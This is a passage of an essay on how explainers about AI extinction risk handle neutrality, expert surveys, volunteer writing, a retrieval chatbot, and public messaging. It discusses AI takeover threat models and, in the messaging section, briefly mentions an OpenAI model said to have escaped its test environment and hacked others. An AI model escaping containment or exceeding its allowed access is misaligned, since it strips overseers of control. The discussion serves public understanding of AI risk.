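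The article does take a position on how serious the risk is. It says it is "no longer reasonable" to dismiss extinction as a fringe concern when many of the field's pioneers are raising alarms. It calls safety research underfunded compared with work on more powerful AI, and hopes that better understanding will build "the collective will to demand better safeguards". That isn't a particular policy, so the article keeps its promise. But a reader who thinks AI companies already have enough safeguards will notice that the article favors more.

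The writers give critics of the whole argument one sentence, which says that some believe human-level AI is many decades away and others think people can control it like any other technology. They name no critics and give no reasons for either view. In the next paragraph they refer to a "growing consensus among experts", although their summary says that experts disagree. The rule permits this brief treatment because most of these critics are presumably not AI safety researchers.

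The article's treatment of a dispute within the field is harder to reconcile with the rule. One heading reads "AI Takeover Leads to Human Extinction", and the writers call extinction the most likely result of deploying a misaligned superintelligence. In a passage quoted in the discussion below *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt puts the chance of literal extinction at only around 25% if AI does take over, though he expects about half of all living people to die in such a takeover. Some survey respondents also distinguished extinction from a permanent loss of control, and one put the chance of extinction itself below 10%. The view that AI could take over without causing extinction looks like one of the major positions, but the article does not mention it.

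### Wikipedia's neutral point of view

Wikipedia has the best-known neutrality rule, called "neutral point of view." It requires editors to describe disputes without taking sides, state uncontested facts plainly, and attribute opinions to the people who hold them. An editor may write that Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks AI will probably kill everyone, but may not state this as fact.

Neutrality rules based on due weight give each view space in proportion to its support among a stated set of sources or experts. Wikipedia measures support among reliable published sources, regardless of what its editors or the general public believe. Its co-founder Jimmy Wales offered a rough test. If most experts hold a view, an editor should easily find it in standard reference works. If a significant minority holds it, the editor should easily be able to name prominent supporters. Wikipedia leaves out the views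 of a tiny minority, except in articles about those views.

An editor can name Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as people who fear extinction from AI, and Yann LeCun as someone who dismisses that fear, so both views easily pass the test for a significant minority. It is much harder to say which, if either, is the majority view.

Due weight guards against false balance, which is presenting views as equally supported when they are not. A programme that gives a geologist and a flat-earther five minutes each misleads its audience even if it quotes both accurately. But someone has to judge how much support each view has. Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other co-founder, objects that talk of "false balance" lets editors choose which views to favour regardless of what the general population thinks, which he considers the opposite of neutrality. This objection is weak for the shape of the Earth, which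 doesn't depend on popular opinion, but stronger for AI, where experts haven't agreed on the risk and have no special authority on the values at stake.

### The IPCC and policy

Wikipedia's readers mostly want to know what is true. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, writes for governments that also have to decide what to do. The IPCC (2010) says it aims to provide information that is "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", including information about options for limiting climate change and adapting to it. The IPCC can therefore compare the effects of a carbon tax with those of a subsidy, as long as it doesn't tell governments to adopt either.

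In its governing principles, the IPCC (1998) asks for reports that are "neutral with respect to policy". It puts disagreements about science, technology or economics in the report, and disagreements about policy in the record of the meeting at which governments considered the report. An AI project could likewise explain disputes about evidence in full on its pages and keep its contributors' political arguments elsewhere.

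It is hard in practice to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. In 2001, IPCC authors published the "burning embers" chart, which used shades of colour to show how various kinds of harm grow as the planet warms. They wanted governments to decide how much warming counted as dangerous. A reviewer for the US government thought the chart came too close to prescribing policy, while other reviewers thought it put the onset of danger too late. When the authors revised it for the next report, an American reviewer again found the chapter too prescriptive, and a German reviewer wanted more discussion of a 2 °C target.

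A list of options can also steer its readers. Many of the IPCC's scenarios for low emissions relied on growing plants for fuel and burying the carbon, a technology that nobody had proved at scale. After 2015 it increasingly appeared in national plans. The scenarios were not recommendations, but they made the technology look like a normal choice. A guide to AI policy would steer readers in a similar way if it covered licensing and liability but left out a halt, or if it gave a halt half its pages.

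### Whose views count

Climate writers can draw on a scientific consensus about the cause of warming, but writers on AI risk first have to choose a group of experts, and the numbers they report depend on which one they choose.

AISafety.info's rule refers to safety researchers. The closest recent evidence of their views comes from 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk and answered its organisers' questions in February 2026. For machine-learning researchers in general, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. It asked 1,321 of them the question in the table below, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

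Forecasting specialists are another possible choice. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who make regular forecasts about AI. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports what the panel said in May and June about catastrophes. A forecasting tournament in 2022 put one question to both experts and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting events.

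| Who answered | What they estimated | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| Machine-learning researchers, 2023 | AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
| Expert forecasting panel, 2026 | An AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
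| Experts in the tournament, 2022 | The same kind of catastrophe, by 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | The same kind of catastrophe, by 2100 | 2.1% |

A site that follows safety leaders could write that experts typically see a one in four chance of disaster. A site that follows machine-learning researchers could write one in twenty, and one that follows superforecasters could write about one in fifty, though for a disaster that most people would survive. Each sentence would fairly summarize one group, but a reader who saw only the word "experts" could not tell which group was meant.

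Some of the difference arises because the groups were asked different questions. The safety leaders estimated the chance of extinction or disempowerment from any cause, and at least one was thinking partly of nuclear war. The question for the machine-learning researchers set no deadline. But the tournament asked experts and superforecasters the same question, and the experts' estimate was still almost six times the superforecasters'.

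The word "catastrophe" needs the same care. The panel that gave 2% or 10% for a catastrophe on the largest scale gave 62% for an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business continues as usual. A financial loss of more than $100 billion with no deaths could count as catastrophic, which makes the finding less alarming.

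Even "AI safety researchers in general" is a vague group. The summit's organisers acknowledge that their sample probably leans towards people who already consider these risks important. In the discussion below the results, one commenter guessed that the people invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. Another listed clusters with different outlooks, including MIRI, Pause AI and academic machine learning. Estimates from the attendees who answered ranged from 5% to 95%, so a site that gave only the median would hide how widely they disagree.

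The same survey raises a problem for AISafety.info's choice of subject. Of the 59 respondents, 43 said the field should put more effort into the risk of people using AI to seize power, which the site's statement puts outside its main subject. The respondents leaned slightly towards less effort on takeover by misaligned AI, which is the site's subject. They may still consider misalignment the larger danger and think it already gets more attention. But a site that wants to reflect the field should at least tell readers about this shift.

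The figure for machine-learning researchers covers a much broader group, but people have questioned it too. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes one researcher who ignored the survey invitation and suspected that people who wanted to be heard were more likely to accept. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. It is also fair to ask about bias because Katja Grace, who leads the survey, has proposed a group to raise the alarm about AI.

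Grace answers the first criticism well. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she reports that 15% of those invited took part, that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else, so enthusiasts can't explain the result. Dietterich's criticism still stands, and Grace largely accepts it, calling the answers rough estimates. The answers are good evidence that concern is common among AI researchers, but poor evidence of how large the risk is. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", presents a newer round from 2024.

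*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, seems to point the other way. Karanam, one of the team, answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". Grace points out that only 4% of those invited took part. Even so, both surveys could be right, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about disinformation. An explainer should use Grace's survey for questions about probability and the London one for questions about priorities.

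A project that counts only experts who know the arguments may just be selecting people who agree with it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the experts least familiar with ideas from AI safety were also the least concerned. They might worry more if they learned the ideas, or people who find the danger implausible might not bother to learn its vocabulary. Grace found that researchers who had thought little about the subject gave the same median as the rest, which is some evidence against the first explanation.

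Due weight also works badly with probabilities. A researcher who answers 5% thinks AI will probably not cause extinction or something similar, but still sees a one in twenty chance that it will. An editor could count that person as a sceptic or as an alarmed expert, and give that camp more space. The mean answer to the same question was 16.2%, about three times the median, because a minority gave much higher numbers. In some groups, nobody holds the middle view. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* brought together 22 people who disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. An explainer is more accurate if it names the group and reports the spread of answers instead of trying to combine them into one expert view.

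### Does choosing extinction take a side?

A critic could accept every sentence on AISafety.info and still object that the site took a side by choosing to write about extinction. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues against that choice in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, which reports on automated decision-making in Europe.

In 1953, Kayser-Bril writes, tobacco executives decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research, and other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives do the opposite and draw attention to an enormous harm in the future. In the spring of 2023, while European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing discrimination and deepfakes, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, which none of them observed. By September, the president of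 the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating warnings of extinction and praising voluntary rules that AI companies had designed. A few months later, Kayser-Bril writes, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

If Kayser-Bril is right, even a careful article about extinction helps the companies, whatever its writers intend, because it takes attention away from discrimination. Wikipedia's editors accept part of this premise. Their NPOV dispute page lists an article's choice of facts, subject and title as possible sources of bias.

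The sequence of events does not show that the companies planned it. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed the story worked than that they made a secret agreement. The companies also did not invent the argument, since Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom were making it years before there was an AI Act to weaken. And a warning can be true even if a company has an interest in it. But the worry about attention applies even if nobody planned anything, and a site can't dismiss it by saying that it is sincere.

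The best reply is that every explainer has to choose a subject. Governments assigned human-induced climate change to the IPCC, and readers don't take this as a judgment that malaria matters less. AISafety.info's writers chose their own subject, so they should explain their choice more fully. They declare it at the top of their statement. In the current version, they also add that many smaller risks are significant, a point missing from the corresponding line of an earlier version. In a working draft, AISafety.info editors planned a separate page on who writes and funds the site.

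Some people will think a project has chosen the wrong subject, and declaring the subject doesn't answer them. Wikipedia lets an article about a minority view spend most of its length on that view, as long as it also explains what the majority thinks. AISafety.info could do something similar in two sentences: "Most AI researchers consider extinction from AI unlikely, though many see a real chance of it. Some critics think that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing."

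### Should the training of more powerful AI be paused?

To show how the rules differ, here are short answers that each would allow to the same question.

- AISafety.info: "Safety researchers disagree. Many think a pause would give them time to learn how to control advanced AI. Others fear that less careful developers would catch up, or that progress would jump when the pause ended."
- Wikipedia: "In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for a longer and stricter one. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch has suggested that the call served to distract politicians from existing harms."
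- IPCC: "A pause could lower the risk of catastrophe by giving researchers more time, or raise it by helping less careful developers. It would also delay benefits such as new medicines. The evidence on the size of these effects is weak."

AISafety.info's real answer, *Would a slowdown in AI capabilities development decrease existential risk?*, is longer and, in several ways, good. It opens by saying, accurately, that people concerned about AI safety are deeply divided. In interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), some safety experts asked about their movement's mistakes named its advocacy of an unhelpful pause, while others named its past neglect of policy.

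The writers give the arguments against a slowdown about twice as much space as the arguments for it, but they follow most of the arguments against with a reply and leave the arguments for unanswered. For instance, they report the fear that China would take the lead, then the response that a superintelligence nobody can control would probably kill everyone, no matter who built it. An editor who only counted words would wrongly conclude that the page favors the case against a slowdown.

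The title also narrows the policy question. People who ask whether AI training "should" be paused may care about jobs, medicine and national power as well as extinction, but the title covers only whether a slowdown would "decrease existential risk". The writers mention delayed medical advances only in their last paragraph, where they add that supporters of a slowdown think these are worth giving up for a while. This focus suits a site about extinction, but it doesn't fully answer most readers' question.

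Wikipedia's rule includes people whom AISafety.info's rule leaves out, such as Kayser-Bril, and makes it easy to check who said what. Wikipedia's editors would also try to work the objections into the account instead of separating them under "for" and "against". But a reader can finish such an article knowing everyone's opinion of a pause and still have little idea what it would do.

The IPCC's approach deals with that directly, but it needs evidence that hardly exists. The forecasting panel did not estimate the effects of a pause. Its median expert gave a catastrophe by 2100 a 10% chance if AI progress was rapid and 2% if it was slow, but progress could be slow because AI turns out to be hard to improve. That is very different from governments holding back companies that could go faster, because those companies might stockpile computing power and make a sudden leap once the restrictions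 ended.

A volunteer site can't reproduce the IPCC's reviews by experts and governments, but it can copy the way the IPCC separates evidence from value judgments. Its writers could explain what a pause might do to the risk of extinction, to competition with China and to medical research, name the people who hold each view, and say where nobody has good evidence. They would then let readers decide how much delay to new medicines they would accept for a safer future.

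## Writing and maintaining a community-built explanatory resource

A neutrality rule tells writers how to treat disputed questions, but someone still has to decide which questions to answer, write and check the answers, and notice when they go out of date. Any of these jobs can bias a site even if every sentence on it follows the rule. AISafety.info has done most of this work in open documents and forum posts, so outsiders can follow how it produces its answers.

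### How AISafety.info began

Rob Miles makes YouTube videos about AI safety, and viewers leave more questions under them than one person can answer. Around 2020, volunteers on his Discord server began answering those questions together, using a bot called Stampy to pass the questions along. The name comes from a thought experiment Miles uses about a machine that collects stamps so single-mindedly that it destroys everything else. The answers grew into a website. After some people warned that serious readers would dismiss Stampy, the team built a plainer version and later moved the site to AISafety.info.

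In early 2023, AISafety.info began paying writers through its *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship*, which offered up to five people $2,500 a month for three months of full-time work. "Distillation" means condensing specialist material into answers that newcomers can follow. Rick Schwall of Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens, a small funder, paid for the first round. AISafety.info ran a second round from July to October 2023 at the same rate, with at least five places. Three days after it ended, the team announced a "soft launch" to readers of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, with 280 answers live and hundreds more in draft.

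*Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, AISafety.info's funding application from the same year, reports about $46,000 from Schwall's organisation and $54,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, both for fellowships. Lightspeed Grants had offered $75,000 for another round but had not accepted a larger request to pay for software development, which volunteers did in their free time. Dividing the first $100,000 by the 280 live answers gives a cost of about $360 each, but this is only a rough guide because volunteers wrote some of the answers and the fellows also worked on drafts that were not yet live.

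Steven Kaas, who led the fellows, counted 15,000 unique visitors in the 30 days before the soft launch. He added that the number was not much of a guide to the longer term.

### Choosing the questions

The Stampy team also gathered questions through a forum thread that it planned to repeat every month. The team invited people to ask anything about the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work a person can, without having to read anything first. It could then reuse good questions and answers on the site. Visitors to the site could type a question into the search box and request an answer if they found none, as the fellows explained in AISafety.info's *Stampy's AI Safety Info New Distillations* (2023).

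This method needs few resources and captures how people phrase their questions, but it only reaches people who have already found the thread. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers also care about animal welfare, one person asked why researchers want AI to share human values and ignore the interests of animals. That is a good question, but someone who has just heard about AI risk on the radio would probably first ask why nobody can switch the AI off. People also rarely ask about things they feel sure of. For example, someone who assumes that only a conscious machine could be dangerous will not ask whether that is true.

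M. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman developed a method for finding such assumptions, which they set out in *Risk Communication: A Mental Models Approach* (2002). (Ann Bostrom is not the Nick Bostrom who wrote *Superintelligence*.) A mental model is a person's picture of how a danger works: what causes it, what it leads to and what anyone can do about it. The method runs roughly like this:

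1. Researchers draw an expert model, a diagram with an arrow from each factor to the factors it influences, and ask specialists to correct it.
2. They interview a few dozen lay people. They begin with a request as open as "Tell me about radon" and follow up on whatever the person mentions, so that they don't suggest answers.
3. They compare each interview with the diagram, to see what people know, what they miss and what they get wrong.
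4. They turn the beliefs they found into a questionnaire for a larger sample, to learn how common each one is.
5. They write a text about the gaps that matter most for people's decisions, and test it on new readers.

Misconceptions about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, show why the interviews are worth the effort. Radon decays within days, so the problem goes away soon after the gas stops getting in, but some people believed that it contaminates a house permanently. A homeowner who believes this has little reason to test for radon, since a bad result would seem to mean the house is ruined. A list of submitted questions might never reveal this belief, and an accurate leaflet about radon and lung cancer would not correct it.

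The method is harder to use for AI because it needs an expert model, and AI experts disagree about which arrows belong in it. For example, only some experts draw one from "more capable" to "seeks resources". A team that built its diagram from the views of safety researchers alone would have to record the views of Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, as misconceptions. It could avoid this by marking the disputed arrows and treating doubts about them as positions in an ongoing debate. The interviews would still be useful for identifying beliefs that nearly all experts reject, such as the idea that programmers write a chatbot's replies in advance.

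AISafety.info has made one attempt to hear from people outside its usual audience. Before filming a 12-minute video for its home page, the team posted the script with a survey and asked readers of AI risk forums to send both to friends and family who weren't convinced of the danger. These reviewers could point out confusing passages, but the script was nearly ready to film, which was late to learn that it addressed the wrong question. Because they were friends and relatives of forum readers, they also may not have been typical of people outside that audience.

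### Drafting and review

The instructions for a writing weekend that AISafety.info held in June 2023 give the clearest account of how an answer gets written. A writer picks a question from a public list and checks that nobody else has claimed it. The writer then drafts a few paragraphs, with links to fuller sources, in that question's Google document. Other people comment and suggest changes, but one main author has the final say over the draft. When the draft seems ready for criticism, the author tags "@feedback" on Discord to alert a group of volunteers. After plenty of feedback, the author can tag "@reviewer" to ask for the answer to go on the site, and editors may still change it then.

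Writers could use a language model for a first draft if they labeled the draft as model-written and took responsibility for any fabrications in it. The team told them not to do this unless they knew the subject well enough to spot fabrications. This rule is sensible, but it is hardest to meet for newcomers, who are the most likely to want the help.

The team chose its fellows partly for the quality of their answers and partly for their feedback to other writers, which it measured with EigenKarma, a scoring system based on "stamps" that contributors gave one another for helpful comments. Miles was responsible for quality overall. Choosing fellows this way is good for finding clear writers who are pleasant to work with, but poor for finding people who think the site's whole argument is mistaken, since they are unlikely to spend weeks editing it or to collect many stamps.

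The team's questions to reviewers have a similar gap. AISafety.info's *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* lists six things the team wanted to know, starting with where its answers were factually or logically wrong and where they left out key information. The list does not include whether people who reject the argument would recognise their own view on the site.

In *Community Feedback Request*, the team asked whether its newer introductions conveyed the risks that worried reviewers, and described the introductions as "a frank presentation of our beliefs". One commenter recommended expandable sections, because people who don't find an answer to their "pet objection" won't be persuaded. The team thanked the commenter and asked about layout. Nobody in the exchange questioned whether persuading readers was the aim. Persuading readers that the risk is real doesn't break the site's promise not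 to advocate a particular policy, but that aim may help explain why *A case for AI safety* gives critics of the whole argument a single sentence.

The team could fix this with little effort by asking one informed sceptic to read each major article before publication. The sceptic would only need to confirm that the article states the sceptical view in a way a sceptic would accept, even if they disagreed with the article itself.

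### Publication, reuse and correction

Every answer on AISafety.info has an edit button that opens the Google document behind it, where any reader can comment on a specific sentence. Most Wikipedia edits take effect at once, but on AISafety.info an editor has to accept them first. This review keeps out vandals but also delays corrections until someone reads them.

Editors also use these documents to communicate with one another, keeping abandoned drafts and notes below a line marked "Scratchpad". In the document behind AISafety.info's statement of purpose, one editor noted that the page resembles another, "What is Stampy's AI Safety Info?" An editor who updates one of two similar pages can easily forget the other, leaving the two inconsistent.

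The team releases its text under a permissive licence, so others can reuse it. In 2023 it was discussing partnerships with several groups, including the Campaign for AI Safety, that would have used its answers in their social media campaigns. Text that is neutral on policy can therefore reach people as part of a campaign for particular policies. Readers who first see an answer in a campaigner's post will probably take it for the campaigner's own words, however carefully AISafety.info worded it.

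The largest update since the soft launch has been two new introductions, one a 16-minute read and the other a series of 14 short articles. The team expected them to get anywhere from a few thousand to tens of thousands of views, helped by a video from Miles. It makes sense for a small team to rewrite the pages most visitors see first, though hundreds of older answers still need attention.

### How the chatbot answers a question

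No team can write an answer to every question, so AISafety.info added a chatbot for the less common ones. According to AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, it works as follows:

1. The program looks for a human-written answer on the site and shows it if there is one.
2. If there is none, it searches a curated collection of articles and blog posts on AI safety for passages relevant to the question.
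3. It gives those passages to a language model and instructs the model to summarise them.
4. It shows the summary with links to the sources.

Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Such systems typically convert each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. They convert the question in the same way and pick the few passages whose lists are closest to the question's list. The language model then works mainly from those passages, which makes it less likely to invent things, though it still can, as AISafety.info warns its visitors.

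The choice of documents in the collection can bias the answers even if the model summarises them fairly. Suppose nine in ten of the relevant passages come from researchers who fear extinction and one in ten from sceptics, and the program picks five at random. The chance that all five come from worried researchers is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so more than half of the answers would include nothing from a sceptic.

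The team has described the collection as "alignment literature", meaning work on how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and sceptics write little of it. A real search could make this tilt worse because it picks texts that match the question rather than picking at random. A sceptic who writes about "hype" and "science fiction" uses different words from a visitor who asks about "misaligned superintelligence", so the sceptic's essay may rank low even if it answers the question. Readers can use the links to catch an invented claim, but not to find an essay the program never retrieved.

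The designers can reduce the tilt by adding the best sceptical essays to the collection and reserving one of the five places for them when a question is disputed. They could also publish the list of sources, so that critics can see what is missing.

AISafety.info's donation appeal, *Keep Stampy Alive*, promised to finish "an improved chatbot that MIRI is happy with". MIRI, which campaigns for a worldwide halt, may simply want the chatbot to state MIRI's arguments correctly, which is reasonable. But if MIRI is the only outside organisation the chatbot has to satisfy, its developers will have more reason to correct answers that are unfair to MIRI than answers that are unfair to MIRI's opponents.

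### A single author, a textbook and a wiki written by AI

Nicky Case, who makes interactive explainers, began publishing *AI Safety for Fleshy Humans* in 2024 with Hack Club, a network of teenage programmers. It is a long illustrated guide in three parts, with comics, jokes and expandable notes. Case chose every example, so the guide has a consistent voice that a group of volunteers would struggle to match. Case can also include opinions presented as personal, which readers can discount. But the guide depends on one person's time. The parts came out months apart, and if Case moves on, nobody else has an obvious right to revise them.

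The AI Safety Atlas is an online textbook from the French Center for AI Safety. The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco is a separate organisation with its own course. The textbook's long chapters, written by named authors, cover subjects such as AI capabilities, governance and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Classes that work through a textbook chapter together soon find the explanations nobody understands, and websites rarely get this kind of review. A textbook is slower to update than a website because later chapters build on earlier ones. An author who changes a definition in the second chapter has to check all the chapters that use it.

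By contrast, Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute has Anthropic's Claude write all of his Longterm Wiki. A basic page costs about $3 to $6, perhaps a hundredth of what an AISafety.info answer cost by the rough estimate above. At that price Gooen could replace a page every month, so outdated pages should be much less of a problem.

The wiki has strict rules about tone. Its *Response Pages Style Guide*, which covers pages about ways of reducing AI risk, requires neutral language and separate sections on limitations and open questions. *Common Writing Principles* tells writers to give "15–40%" instead of "30%" for an uncertain chance of success, because a single number implies false precision.

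These rules make the pages sound balanced, but a page can favor one view in neutral language. Gooen wants the wiki to represent roughly the median view of longtermists, people who give great weight to humanity's long-run future. He also warns that a percentage without a citation may be Claude's guess. Giving a guess as a range can mislead readers further, because "15–40%" looks more like the result of a calculation than "30%" does.

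A more serious flaw is that the style guide's scoring rules give each page bonuses for length and citations, so citations can raise a page's quality score even if they don't support its claims. The guide's standard instructions call for Claude to research the subject and add recent papers, but not to check afterwards that each paper supports the sentence that cites it.

A statistic on the wiki's page about the Giving Pledge shows why that check matters. Very rich people who sign the pledge promise to give away at least half their wealth during their lives or at death. When the statistic, a figure of 36%, came up in a forum discussion, Gooen traced it to a report by the Institute for Policy Studies and concluded that the source basically supported the point.

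The source is real and its numbers are close to the figure, but the exact percentage is unclear. In the passage Gooen quotes, 22 American signers have died. One of them, Chuck Feeney, gave away his whole fortune while alive. Eight "fulfilled their pledges", and "the remaining 13" gave away less than half. Eight out of 22 is 36%, but the groups add up to 22 only if Feeney is not one of the eight. In that case, nine people kept the pledge, or 41%. The institute also notes that some of the 13 estates are still being settled, so the number could rise.

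Either way, most of the signers who died had not given away half their wealth, so the wiki's general point is still right. But a reader who quoted 36% might be repeating a mistake that anyone could find by adding three numbers. A single check can't show how often the wiki's figures are wrong. Gooen recommends being "a bit paranoid" about its specifics, which is good advice but hard to follow for readers who use the wiki so they don't have to read the sources.

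### Where explainers go wrong

Insider vocabulary is the easiest failure for an outsider to spot. At the soft launch, the site's introduction began by saying that AI systems had grown "increasingly capable". One commenter, who was not an AI expert and tried to read it as a complete beginner would, asked, "Capable of what? What kind of systems?" The editors agreed to add some text but pointed out that explaining everything would make the introduction too long. Answers from enthusiasts can contain much worse jargon. In the thread for beginners, one reply explained the danger of AI in terms of "internally targetable maximization-flavored search". People who have spent years on the forum may not notice such phrases, so editors need outsiders to help find them.

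Stale answers are harder to notice because they were once right. In the same thread, someone's list of developments that should make people less worried about AI included "More SBFs entering the funding ecosystem". SBF is Sam Bankman-Fried, then a major donor to AI safety. His cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. A project's pages about itself go stale too. *Stampy's AI Safety Info*, the AISafety.info donation page, still says that donations will let the team continue its fellowships and that with more money it may hire a chief executive, while the appeal that begins "Stampy is about to die" appears further down the same page.

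Reviewers who share an outlook tend to mistake disagreement for ignorance. The person who asked about animals then doubted a common assumption in the field, that aligning AI with anyone at all is harder than extending that alignment to billions of people with conflicting values. One reply called the assumption a straightforward inference for anyone who understands the literature. The questioner answered that they knew the literature moderately well but disagreed with some of its key assumptions. Another participant said more candidly that most people in the field believe it ultimately because the community has agreed to assume it. An article based on this thread could easily include only the first of these replies.

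To its credit, the AISafety.info team acknowledged in its 2023 funding application that presenting views common among AI safety researchers could lead people to make bad decisions, either because the views are mistaken or because readers absorb only half of them. Its example was a reader who becomes convinced that AI will be very powerful but not that it is hard to control, and who might then conclude that their country should build it first.

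Dependence on a few people is the most damaging problem because it makes the others harder to fix. AISafety.info is not a separate legal entity and is hosted by Ashgro Inc, a nonprofit that handles administration for AI safety projects. The project usually spends about $12,000 a month, but its donation appeal describes a "skeleton crew" and monthly spending of $6,000. The team asked for $40,000, which would cover a little over three months at the usual rate. By May 2026 it had raised $395, enough for about two days at the reduced rate.

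Readers can't tell from an answer page whether an editor checked the article last week or nobody has opened it since 2023. The first signs of neglect are comments that get no reply and requested answers that never appear. The team could put the date of the last review on every answer. If it can't keep hundreds of answers current, it could also take down the ones about particular companies and systems, which go out of date fastest, and keep the ones that explain lasting arguments.

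## Putting the risk into words for the public

A text can change which policies its readers support even if it recommends none. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested how a representative sample of 2,142 Americans responded to positive and negative accounts of AI's effect on the environment. The positive account made people less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI.

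Writers on extinction risk can influence readers when they decide which harm to mention first, how to state a probability, how to describe expert disagreement, what emotion to aim for and what title to use.

### Which harm to lead with

An article about AI risk could open with a superintelligent system that takes over the world, or with an accountant who loses her job to a chatbot. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, would choose the accountant. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, and they want the public to press politicians for rules on AI. They give three psychological reasons why messages about extinction fail to achieve this:

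- Mortality avoidance: Reminders of death make people defensive, so they avoid or reject the message. The authors suspect that a line like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" catches people's attention and then loses it.
- Exponential growth bias: People underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling. A forecast in which AI speeds up its own development therefore feels unrealistic to them.
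- No personal reference points: People engage more with information that they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

Trippenbach and colleagues took these ideas from research on other subjects and acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the ideas work for AI. Jeffrey Ladish, the former Anthropic engineer, has had a different experience. He told video makers that when he says "I think we might all die" to people in bars and airports, they ask to hear more, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Writers may also be able to supply the missing personal connection. In experiments for *The As-If Machine* (2026), an AI tool helped people imagine what a distant policy risk would mean for their own lives, which made the risk feel closer. The researchers caution that a more specific scenario isn't always more credible.

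The main evidence about AI itself in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* is a survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The team wrote 18 short messages, three each about jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages picked at random and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

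This method ranks messages against one another, so it can't show whether the best one would get anybody to sign a petition. Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. One unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the overall score for mental health, and a clumsy line about extinction could have done the same for existential risk. According to the abstract, existential risk came last in all demographic groups, but in the detailed results it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Even the winning theme has a weakness, because people in focus groups who worried about their jobs rarely connected this to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

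The team also notes that few people searched online for "AI extinction" even after the open letter and the one-sentence statement of 2023. That was before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about extinction. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026), while Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million. Viewing a post takes far less effort than writing to a politician, but these numbers count against the idea that most people ignore talk of extinction.

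Writers may be able to cover both near and distant harms. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women used dials to record their reactions to messages about AI. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, then describing an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then turning to future catastrophes. Focus groups are weaker evidence than a large survey, but this order at least leaves room for catastrophic risk in the message.

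### Does a harm chosen to mobilise people still inform them?

Trippenbach and colleagues say openly that they want to mobilise people, so they aren't posing as neutral. A project that promises to inform would have more trouble following their advice, mainly because of how they use the availability heuristic (people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind). They point out that news about a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot leads people to think such deaths are more common than they may be. They then treat vivid stories of present harm as useful for making AI more salient "regardless of how common they may be".

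A writer who picks a true story because it will make people overestimate a danger is not informing them. Stating how many such cases are known would correct the false impression, though it might make the story less effective at getting people to act.

A better reason to lead with a near harm is that it can help explain the distant one. If a chatbot encourages a user to self-harm although its developers trained it not to, readers can see that developers do not yet reliably control their systems, which is a central step in the argument about extinction. The accountant's lost job does not help explain this, because the software did exactly what her employer wanted. A writer who opens with her story to make readers worry about a takeover is using fear of job loss to recruit people to a different cause. Writers can check their motives by asking whether they would keep the example if it mobilised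 fewer people.

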